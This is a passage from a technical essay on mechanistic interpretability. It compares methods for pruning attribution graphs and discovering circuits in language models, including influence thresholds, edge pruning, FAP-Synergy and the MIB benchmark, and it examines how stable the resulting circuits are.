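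Ameisen and colleagues published one sweep over thresholds for a real prompt, which contains another invented acronym. Given "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the model continues with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The early cuts also save the most work, because the maximum number of connections falls from more than 27,000 with 236 nodes to fewer than 1,500 with 55. The loss per node grows at every step, and nothing in these four rows singles out 0.8 as a stopping point.

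Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and explain that they set them by hand, to balance keeping the important paths against getting a graph small enough to interpret. That is sensible for an exploratory tool, but it means that the number of nodes in a default graph partly reflects how much its designers thought a person could read. If someone reports that a behaviour "involves 55 features", a full account would at least give the threshold. Testing whether the main explanation of a circuit holds at other thresholds requires comparisons across many prompts.

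The same thresholds can also produce very different reductions. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the two-step method to an image-generating diffusion model and kept Anthropic's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98. Pruning cut nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10, far less than in Anthropic's language models. This may be partly because the graph had combined nodes from different positions before pruning.

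Others have picked different thresholds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses 0.95 and ranks only the features, leaving tokens and error nodes out of the total. This typically keeps 200 to 700 features. Because the total covers different nodes, this 0.95 isn't directly comparable to the 0.95 in Anthropic's sweep.

Besides pruning, researchers can make a graph smaller by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2, using transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruning each one's graphs to different degrees. For a given final size, combining the methods gave the best replacement scores. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. For a final graph with 20 features per token,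 the transcoder would have 100 to 200 active features per token.

This result is good evidence that pruning is useful, but the replacement score comes from the same normalised, unsigned edge weights that the pruning rule uses to choose nodes. A rule that keeps the most influential nodes will naturally do well on that score. To find out whether influence is the right thing to preserve, researchers have to change the original model and see what happens. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activity or its direct edge to the output did.

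### What the ranking favours

Dropping the minus signs prevents positive and negative effects from canceling out. If the calculation kept the signs, a node that pushed the output strongly up along one path and strongly down along another could have an influence near zero and be pruned despite these strong effects.

Ignoring signs can cause the opposite mistake, which is to rank a feature highly when its effects cancel out. Suppose that a feature g is the only input to two others, one of which adds 5 to the output while the other subtracts 5. A third feature, unconnected to g, also adds 5. Two thirds of the output's unsigned input then comes through g, so g has an influence of 0.67 and will rank near the top. But removing g would not change the output. The ranking measures the total size of the effects that pass through a node, so a person has to look at the signs of the edges to find the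 net effect.

Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero instead of making them positive. In the first example, this leaves f3 with no influence and b with only its path through f2. The variant might be fine for a diagram of what supports an answer, but it would be a bad choice for studying what kept a model from giving one.

The method also ranks nodes individually, which puts features with a shared role at a disadvantage. For example, an output might get 6 from one feature and 0.1 from each of 40 others, where the large feature depends on one token and the 40 small ones depend on another. Together, the small features supply 40% of the output's input, but pruning at the default threshold removes all 40 and keeps the two tokens and the large feature. If the 40 features were merged into one node before pruning, that node would have an influence of 0.4, the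 same as the token it depends on.

Transcoders do split jobs like this, although usually less evenly. In the diagram for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the box for saying a word that starts with D contains six features. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a better transcoder may make this problem worse by dividing a concept into pieces that are each too weak to survive pruning.

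The same bias probably favors error nodes. One error node holds everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position, while the part it captured is spread over many features. If the two parts are equally important, the error node will outrank every one of those features and use up some of the 80% without giving the reader any information.

Similarly, features that appear in almost every prompt of a given kind can crowd out more specific ones because they carry so much of the influence. Hanna and Ameisen encountered this problem when they studied planning in Qwen-3 models. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, usually gets this right, and its graphs contain features for "accountant" that are active before the model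 writes "an".

These planning features carried only a small share of the influence between the prompt and the output. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that much of the rest runs through features that promote articles in general, both "a" and "an". Yet the planning features clearly mattered. Setting them to zero made the models worse at sentences that needed "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on the ones they had been getting wrong. Performance on sentences that needed "a" hardly changed in either case.

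The planning features survived pruning often enough for the researchers to notice them, so the default settings didn't hide the mechanism here. But the features' rank doesn't reflect how much they mattered to the choice of "an" over "a". The influence score covers everything that raised or lowered the score of "an", and a large part of that is the need for an article of either kind.

Circuit-tracer already subtracts the average score over the whole vocabulary when it computes the edges into an output token, so a feature that raises every token's score equally gets an edge of zero. A feature that raises only "a" and "an" still gets an edge to each. For such cases, users can trace the difference between two tokens' scores, and anything that raises both by the same amount then has no direct edge to the output.

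*DifFRACT* addresses a different form of crowding by giving groups of nodes separate quotas. Its diffusion model processes image and text in two streams, and the paper applies the 0.8 pruning threshold to each stream separately, so nodes from one can't displace nodes from the other. A researcher could do the same for early and late layers, or for features and error nodes, but would have to choose a threshold for each extra quota.

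## Other rules for deciding what to keep

Influence pruning uses only the attribution graph. It keeps the nodes with the most weight running through them, without checking whether the original model could still give its answer using only those nodes. Most other methods for finding circuits include some form of this check. They look for a small part of the model that preserves the output when the rest receives the wrong information.

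Researchers often develop these methods on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". They write a corrupted version of the prompt with different names and run the model on both. They then patch one part of the model, which means replacing its value on the original prompt with its value on the corrupted one. If the answer hardly changes, they can discard that part.

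The circuit found by patching depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Patching a part that has the same value on both prompts changes nothing, so an IOI circuit tends to leave out parts that represent what the two sentences share, such as being in English. Influence pruning uses a single prompt, so it doesn't exclude parts for this reason.

### From removing edges to learning masks

Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set amount. Its edges connect attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much coarser units than features. Even so, the number of tests grows with the number of edges, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, 2024). ACDC still performs well on small models. *IBCircuit*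 (2026) tests how well ACDC and a newer method recover circuits that people had worked out by hand in GPT-2. The newer method did better on IOI, but ACDC did better on a task about choosing a later year.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), also from 2023, estimates the result of every test at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the edge's values on the original and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the edge's value. If those values are 2.0 and 0.5 and the gradient is 0.3, patching should lower the output score by about 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is wrong if the gradient changes between the two values, and it ignores the effect of removing other edges at the same time.

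Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses which edges to keep by training a mask between 0 and 1 for each edge. An edge carries its original value when its mask is 1, its corrupted value when the mask is 0, and a mixture in between. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible towards 0. A final threshold then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Because the masks are trained together, the method can keep an edge because it is useful in combination with others.

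On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits that matched GPT-2's output as well as the next-best method's circuits did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. On CodeLlama-13B, circuits with about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges matched its performance at evaluating true-or-false expressions. That is still about 1,500 edges, far too many for a readable diagram.

Training masks is slow. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) reports that Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds on GPT-2, while EAP took 4 seconds. The paper's hybrid method uses EAP for a lenient first round of pruning, then trains masks on the remaining edges. It took 1,579 seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.759, close to Edge Pruning's 0.772 and above EAP's 0.698.

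The hybrid also kept the "S-inhibition" attention heads, some of which a strict EAP cut removes. These heads stop GPT-2 from repeating the subject's name (John, in the example). Their individual scores are low because they work by influencing other heads, but the lenient first cut kept them for the mask training. Gu and colleagues tested only IOI on GPT-2 and did not tune the first cut, so it is unclear how lenient it has to be for other tasks or models.

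Another way to save time is to mask nodes instead of edges, since a model has far fewer of them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks on whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at once. If a block's mask ends up at zero, everything inside the block is removed too. On IOI, this removed half of GPT-2's MLP blocks and most of the neurons in its MLP layers, whereas Edge Pruning left every MLP block connected. Node pruning took about 6 minutes instead of 46 and used less than a fifth of the memory.

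The smaller circuits were less faithful on all three tasks, though only slightly on the one about choosing a later year. The usual measure of faithfulness is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. On IOI, it was 0.47 for node pruning and 0.17 for Edge Pruning. Node pruning also gives a list of parts with no arrows between them. When Haider and colleagues pruned edges afterwards, they removed only another 3.7 percentage points of edges on IOI.

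### When parts cover for each other

Testing parts one at a time can rank them in the wrong order. GPT-2 has "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer, and backup heads that take over if the name movers fail. Patching the name movers therefore does little damage. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups. When some later components were also held at their original values so they could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

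JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads together. It starts with large sets, finds which heads increase a set's effect, and then shrinks the sets to separate the heads from each other. This finds pairs of heads that matter only together without testing every combination, which would be impossible in any sizeable model.

The same problem is severe with transcoder features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared five ways of choosing features from cross-layer transcoders on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They set a budget of K features per prompt, counting a feature once for each token where it is active. The tasks were IOI and completing the documentation of Python functions.

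Their basic score, feature attribution patching (FAP), adapts EAP to features that write to several layers:

score(f, t) = Σₛ [Δa(f, t) × W(f→s)] · g(s, t)

Here Δa is the difference in the activation of feature *f* at token *t* between the two prompts, W(f→s) is the list of numbers the feature writes to layer *s*, and g is the gradient of the output measure at that layer. The sum covers every layer the feature writes to. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and writes to two layers. If each unit of activation raises the output measure by 0.05 through one layer and 0.02 through the other, the score is 3 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.21. FAP keeps the K highest scores, ignoring signs.

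A variant, FAP-Synergy, gives a second chance to features near the cut-off. It measures how much of the model's behaviour, M, two features recover together beyond what they recover separately:

synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

If *b* recovers 0.1 alone, *c* recovers 0.2 alone and the pair recovers 0.5, the synergy is the extra 0.2. The method measures the synergy between each borderline feature and eight features that are clearly inside the circuit, takes the median, and rescales it by the usual effect of those eight features. It then adds three times the result to the borderline feature's score.

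One feature that the method saved from pruning in Llama responds to words starting with J. It had a synergy of 0.16 with a feature for given names and −0.38 with a feature for "Jacob", which carries much of the same information. The method counts negative synergy as zero, so it doesn't penalise duplicates, and part of a small budget can still go to features that repeat each other.

The other three methods ranked features by activation, by patching them individually, or by CLT-RelP, which adapts the relevance-based estimate Arora and colleagues used for neurons. The table gives the average KL divergence (lower is better) from Llama on IOI.

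| Method | K = 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| CLT-RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Synergy helps at 50 features but hardly at all at 100 or more. FAP-Synergy with 50 features does as well as FAP with 75, so a third fewer features need labelling. In a separate tuning run at 100 features, the best synergy setting lowered the divergence by only 0.001.

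Patching features individually works well at first and then stalls. On average, only 255 features per prompt had any measurable effect in Llama and 185 in Gemma, out of more than 4,000 active ones. The method can't rank the rest, so it adds them at random. Chen, He and Mesgarani attribute this to redundancy. If two features carry the same information, removing either one has little effect because the other still supplies it, so both appear useless. This is probably right, but it doesn't fully explain why FAP does so much better, since FAP approximates the same one-feature test. Perhaps FAP can use gradients to rank features whose effects on the output are too small to measure directly.

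At 400 features, FAP, FAP-Synergy and CLT-RelP are nearly indistinguishable, and the reason seems to be that they add largely the same features next. The paper instead attributes this to a budget large enough to include most of the features that matter, so that the exact order around the cut-off stops making a difference. That seems less likely, because going from 400 to 800 features still lowers the divergence from 0.53 to 0.22, so many of the features outside the first 400 clearly matter. The two weaker methods don't converge with these three even at 800.

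Circuits small enough for a person to read reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. With 100 features, FAP-Synergy recovered on average 35% of Llama's preference for the right name, compared with 76% at 800. Small circuits can also miss a whole step of the mechanism. On a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, a feature that marks the "and" joining two names was kept at 100 features but not at 50. Keeping fewer features does save money. Labelling and checking a feature with language models cost about 2.4 cents, so 100 features cost at most $2.35 per prompt, while labelling everything active in Llama would cost about $98.

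The study did not include standard influence pruning, so its results don't show whether circuit-tracer users should switch. FAP also requires a suitable corrupted prompt, which is easy to write for IOI and much harder for, say, a refusal or a line of poetry.

### Keeping whole chains

All of these methods select individual parts, with no guarantee that the parts connect. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects complete chains of components in GPT-2. It first rewrites each layer as a sum of separate pieces, with correction terms that make the sum exact, so that removing one chain doesn't affect another that passes through the same MLP.

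They then run ACDC on many prompts that use a skill, such as induction (continuing a repeated sequence). For each prompt, they make one altered text that keeps the background but not the skill, and another that keeps only the last token. A chain's score is the share of prompts for which it appears in the prompt's circuit but in neither altered text's circuit. Keeping chains that scored above about 0.6 to 0.7 gave the best trade-off.

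Removing chains from GPT-2 showed that they are important to its answers, but not that each set implements one skill. When the 466 chains for induction were removed, GPT-2 failed on every induction prompt in the test, while removing 500 random chains left 29% of its answers unchanged. However, removing the chains for other skills did almost the same damage. For example, removing the 325 chains for simply using the previous token left only 8% of the induction answers unchanged.

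The overlap between sets is more informative. Induction depends on using the previous token, and 74% of the edges in the induction chains also appear in the previous-token chains. For ordinary ACDC circuits the overlap is 19%, probably because those circuits contain many other edges. The chains for comparing years share 68% of their edges with the previous-token chains but only 13% with the induction chains, as expected.

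The chains can't reproduce the model's answer on their own, because the method deliberately leaves out everything that isn't specific to the skill. In an attribution graph, a rule that keeps whole chains would avoid stranded nodes, like the input token that lost all its connections in the earlier example. But the rule could easily keep too many nodes, because every node in a chosen chain has to stay.

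### One cut-off, one per layer, or one per node

Raw edge weights can differ greatly in size between layers. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, which studies why models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. Their graphs trace the difference between the scores of a wrong token and a better alternative. Each node is the model's whole internal state at one layer and position, without transcoders. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average relevance of the last position rose from 0.66 at the input to 18.85 at the final layer.

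Their software can prune edges in two ways. A global cut-off keeps every edge above a fixed size. A per-layer cut-off keeps the largest edges between each pair of layers until they cover a set share of the total for that pair. They used the per-layer cut-off with a share of 85%.

For example, suppose the edges between two early layers have sizes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and those between two late layers have sizes 8, 3 and 1. A global cut-off of 0.5 removes all the early edges and none of the late ones. The per-layer rule keeps 0.4 and 0.2 in the early pair, and 8 and 3 in the late pair. It discards the late edge of size 1, even though it is larger than both edges kept in the early pair.

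So a global cut-off will tend to empty the early layers. This is an inference, because Tan and colleagues don't report how many edges each method leaves per layer, and their relevance figures cover only the last position. A per-layer cut-off has the opposite weakness, because it keeps something from every pair of layers that had any edges, even where all the edges are noise. A later step removes some of that noise by deleting anything with no path to the output.

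Influence pruning uses one ranking for the whole graph, but it first divides each node's inputs by their total, so growth in the raw weights doesn't by itself cause early layers to be pruned.

Network science has a method that makes the cut even more local. Researchers who study trade or air traffic face the same problem of dense graphs with very uneven weights, and they call the reduced graph a backbone. The disparity filter, which M. Ángeles Serrano and colleagues introduced in 2009, compares each edge with what chance would produce. If chance alone divided a node's total input among *k* edges, the probability that a given edge would get a share of at least *p* is

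(1 − p)^(k−1)

The filter keeps the edge if this probability is below a chosen level, often 0.05. For a node with 10 inputs, an edge that supplies 40% of the total has a probability of 0.6^9, or about 0.01, so the filter keeps it. An edge that supplies 20% has a probability of 0.8^9, or about 0.13, so the filter removes it. At the 0.05 level, an edge must supply about 28% of the total to be kept when the node has 10 inputs, but only 1.5% when it has 200.

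This test doesn't measure how much the node matters to the output. Suppose the node with 10 inputs has an influence of only 0.001. Its 40% edge then has an influence score of 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, so influence pruning would almost certainly drop it, while the disparity filter keeps it. An edge that supplies 1% of the input to an output node with 200 inputs has an influence score of 0.01, which is 25 times higher, but the disparity filter drops it because chance would produce a share that large about 13% of the time.

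The filter would be more useful for finding what drives a minor feature than for explaining an answer. It also fails on nodes that have few inputs or inputs of nearly equal strength. In the small graph used earlier to explain influence, it would remove every edge into the output, since even the strongest, with 60% of the input and two other inputs beside it, scores only 0.4², or 0.16. It would also remove all the inputs to a node with ten equal ones. It wouldn't help with a role that many weak features share, because each feature would fail the test separately.

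Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor any of the pruning studies above applied the disparity filter to attribution graphs, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A sensible test would be to prune nodes by influence first, then compare the filter with the usual edge threshold when both keep the same number of edges.

### Scoring a method at many sizes

A method can look good at one circuit size and poor at another, so comparing methods at a single threshold is risky. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, scores each method over a range of sizes. Each entry supplies nine circuits for a task, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. The benchmark patches everything outside each circuit and calculates

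faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where *m* is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer to the corrupted prompt. If *m* is 3 for the full model and −3 with everything patched, a circuit with *m* = 1.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6 = 0.75. A circuit with *m* = 6 has a faithfulness of 1.5, which means that it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

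This overshoot improves one summary score and worsens another. The first, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If the two circuits in the example counted equally, CPR would be 1.125 and CMD would be 0.375.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports results from a public competition on the benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples and chose the rest by solving an optimisation problem instead of taking the top scores (*Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, 2025). Mondorf and colleagues averaged three versions of EAP with Edge Pruning (*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit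 Localization Methods*, 2025). The table compares these methods with random choice, plain EAP and EAP-IG, which averages gradients taken at several points between the corrupted and original prompts.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.73 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
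| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |

On IOI, the methods have similar CMD scores, while CPR doubles from plain EAP to the ensemble. Most of that gain is overshoot, where a circuit beats the full model by leaving out the parts that work against the right answer. That improves performance but makes the circuit less faithful to the full model, so CMD is the better guide for a diagram of how the model behaves. The harder tasks leave more room for improvement. On difficult science questions with Llama-3.1, plain EAP had the best CMD, at 0.18.

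*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding strong components that oppose the answer. If the method adds them to the circuit early, faithfulness falls and CMD gets worse. This criticism is fair for small circuits, which may not yet contain enough supporting components to balance the opposing ones.

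Both scores weight all circuit sizes evenly, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants readable diagrams. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking does well. All circuits below 1% together therefore contribute only about 1% of the score. The researchers propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight, and tests of how much removing a circuit damages its own task and other tasks.

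In results reported in October 2026, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the released circuits of MAttr, another recent method, on CMD and on both removal tests, using the benchmark's public test data. The circuits in these comparisons consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks, so a good score doesn't show that a method will choose well among thousands of transcoder features.

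## How much the circuit changes with the settings

On one of Anthropic's acronym prompts, a node threshold of 0.7 left 27 nodes. At the same threshold, Patel and colleagues had about 585 features per graph on Gemma-2-2B, more than twice the number left on the acronym prompt at 0.95. Readers can't tell from the threshold alone whether a graph is a rough outline or a fairly full record.

### One threshold, two graph sizes

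Both figures use the same kind of threshold, a share of the total influence, but the 27 includes every kind of node, while Patel and colleagues counted only features. Counting only features in both would widen the gap.

A threshold set as a share of total influence can keep very different numbers of nodes in graphs of the same size. In a graph of 100 nodes with equal influence, a threshold of 0.7 keeps 70 nodes. If each of the 100 nodes instead has half the influence of the node ranked above it, the top two hold 75% of the total, and the same threshold keeps only one or two.

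Influence is probably more spread out in the Gemma graphs for several reasons. Patel and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, whose longer paths divide the influence among more nodes. But path length can't explain a twentyfold difference, because per-layer paths were only about 1.6 times as long as cross-layer ones on the analogy prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare them. The models and prompts also differ. The 27 nodes come from one prompt, while 585 is a typical figure for 15 varied prompts.

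The prompts probably don't explain most of the difference in graph size. The Dallas question is about as simple as the acronym, and its graph in Gemma still had 42 features at a much stricter threshold of 0.4. Building both kinds of graph for the same prompt in the same model would separate the effect of the transcoder from that of the model. Without such a comparison, the number of nodes and the completeness score (0.58 for the 27-node graph) describe a pruned graph better than its threshold does.

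### Pruning the same graph many times

Even for a single graph, researchers could reasonably choose different thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes trying several and recording which edges survive. The method computes one attribution graph, prunes it with different pairs of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge *e* a stability score:

s(e) = (number of prunings that keep e) / (total number of prunings)

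The small graph used earlier to explain influence has two tokens (a and b), three features (f1 to f3) and one output (L). Three of the prunings already described give these scores:

| Edge | Nodes 0.85, edges 0.98 | Nodes 0.96, edges 0.95 | Nodes 0.96, edges 0.98 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to f1 | kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| f1 to L | kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| f2 to L | – | kept | kept | 0.67 |
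| b to f2 | – | kept | kept | 0.67 |
| a to f2 | – | – | kept | 0.33 |

Parekh calls edges with a score of 1 the "core", which is the consensus circuit, those with at least 0.5 "contingent", and the rest "noise". "Noise" is a misleading name. The edge from a to f2 is in that group, but it supplies a quarter of f2's input and gets a low score only because it is weaker than the others.

The three prunings in the table are nested, meaning each contains every edge of the stricter ones. Their consensus is therefore identical to the strictest pruning, since an edge has to survive that one to survive them all. Parekh states this correctly in the method section but writes in the results section that the consensus of nested prunings equals the loosest one, which must be a slip.

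To keep one pruning from containing another, Parekh crosses the thresholds, pairing lower node thresholds with higher edge thresholds. A pruning with a node threshold of 0.6 and an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges between them. A pruning with a node threshold of 0.9 and an edge threshold of 0.95 keeps many nodes but drops more of their edges. Neither contains the other, so their consensus can differ from both. With nine crossed prunings, the consensus matched one of the nine on 8 of 50 Gemma-2-2B prompts and on none of 20 Llama-3.2-1B prompts.

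Keeping only the edges that survive both prunings may help less than it seems. In the example, those edges have to be strong and connect very influential nodes. A single pruning with both strict thresholds, 0.6 and 0.95, would select for roughly the same things. The results wouldn't match exactly, because the algorithm recalculates edge scores after removing nodes, but the single pruning would be a useful baseline for judging the consensus.

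### How far the prunings agree

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. With nine crossed prunings and no change to the model, prompt or transcoder, the average overlap between two views of the same graph was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share about half their edges.

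Parekh also reports that only 2.5% of edges appeared in every view, while 73% appeared in fewer than half. These figures are weaker evidence of instability than they seem, because they come from a set of three prunings, and the 625 edges in its core match a core that the appendix describes as nested. With nested prunings, the percentages only reflect the sizes of the three graphs, which are about 625, 6,800 and 25,000 edges. The 73% are the edges that only the loosest pruning kept. The overlap of 0.33 is better evidence that the choice of thresholds matters.

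Parekh measures how much of the graph a circuit covers by adding up the absolute weights of the circuit's edges and dividing by the total for the whole graph. The 625-edge core scores 0.78. A second round of pruning, applied to what the core left out, keeps another 35,725 edges and raises the score to 0.96.

The reported scores don't seem to follow this definition. The contingent edges reportedly carry 45% of the total influence. They don't overlap with the core, so the two sets together would account for 123%. In another test, Parekh compared the consensus with the same number of edges drawn at random from all the views combined. With five crossed prunings on Gemma, the consensus did better on only 20 of 50 prompts. If the consensus holds 82% of the weight, the edges outside it hold at most 18%, so a random set could do better only if it consisted mostly of consensus edges. With nine prunings,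 the consensus did better on 37 prompts, which is more plausible but still surprisingly few.

The best single pruning for each prompt also scored higher than the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts, but never by more than 0.02. Anyone could find the best pruning by computing the score for each one, because the score, as defined, uses only the graph. This contradicts Parekh's argument that choosing the best pruning would require knowing the truth about each prompt.

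### Whether stable edges matter to the model

Parekh tested the consensus in the original model on 20 prompts. For each prompt, Parekh patched in the activity of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4. Patching the same number of random nodes gave 6.8, and patching nodes chosen to match the core's influence gave 1.6. Patching every node from all the views gave 34.2, so the core produced 57% of that shift.

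The core's nodes clearly matter, but the matched control is hard to interpret. Nodes with more influence should do better than random ones, yet the matched nodes did worse. Perhaps the core already contained the most influential nodes, which left few good matches. The experiment also patched nodes, while the stability scores are for edges, so it would give the same result if the core had the right nodes but connected them wrongly.

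A more direct test compared an edge's stability with the effect of ablation. The rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two orderings. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and how much removing the first feature changed the second. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but stability doesn't look like a better guide to the effects of ablation than influence is.

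An edge's stability across settings may largely reflect its influence. In a grid of 25 prunings, the edges kept in all 25 had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those kept in only one. This is expected because every pruning ranks edges by influence.

Another of Parekh's tests compares how the core and the full graph divide their influence among the candidate output tokens. The average divergence from the full graph was 0.001 for the core and 0.40 for the same number of edges chosen by influence. A few prompts produced most of that gap. The test also compares graphs without running the model, so it doesn't measure mechanistic faithfulness.

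The method is still useful for identifying arrows that would disappear under slightly different thresholds, and it adds only about 0.2 seconds to building a graph. It doesn't measure how the graph would change with another transcoder or another wording of the prompt.

### Changing the data and the method

Other circuit-finding methods have more settings to vary. Many find one circuit for a whole task by scoring each edge on a set of prompts and combining the scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much these circuits change with the prompts and the choice of method. They used EAP and its gradient-based variants on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

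Some of the variation is in the model itself, where an edge that matters a great deal on one prompt can matter much less on another prompt for the same task. When edges in GPT-2 were patched one at a time to measure their exact effects, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. EAP's estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average.

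To see how this affects the final circuits, they made 100 resampled versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets for the same tasks. The table gives the average overlap between circuits, along with their error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

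| Model and task | Overlap, resampled data | Error | Overlap, new data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The average for resampled data was 0.56 across all models and tasks, but results ranged from circuits that never changed to circuits that shared about a third of their edges.

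Oddly, new data gave more stable circuits than resampling the old data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. That doesn't explain why Llama's error on IOI fell from 0.66 to 0.15 at the same time. The original dataset may have been too small or unrepresentative to give a good circuit. If so, better data would remove some of the instability.

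The choice of method made an even larger difference. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the later-year task, one circuit came from summing edge scores across prompts and patching in average values, and another came from taking the median score and patching in values from the corrupted prompt. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three of 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. If the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the overlap would have been 0.36, so the difference in size doesn't fully explain the low overlap.

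The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. Other circuits for this task, with 16 to 23 edges, also had errors of 0.20, and on IOI, circuits with 3 to 12 edges had errors of about 0.7. The two circuits may both be good explanations of the same behaviour, but if the error hardly depends on which edges a circuit contains, the edges may instead contribute little to reproducing that behaviour. Comparing these errors with that of an empty circuit would help to distinguish these possibilities.

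The circuits aren't arbitrary, however. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for GPT-2 on the later-year task and collected 330 circuits. Of 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. Four of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the paper's list of frequencies, although its text gives seven. The most common, from MLP layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The methods therefore consistently exclude nearly all of the model as irrelevant to the task and usually include the same few important edges, but they differ on most of the other edges that appeared in any circuit.

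Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets to be called stable. In their resampling tests, only GPT-2's circuits for subject–verb agreement met this standard.

They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is unstable if it changes when the data or settings change. More data or better estimates might fix this. A circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data. Non-identifiability would produce results like theirs, but so could sampling noise and estimation error.

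### Different circuits, same behaviour

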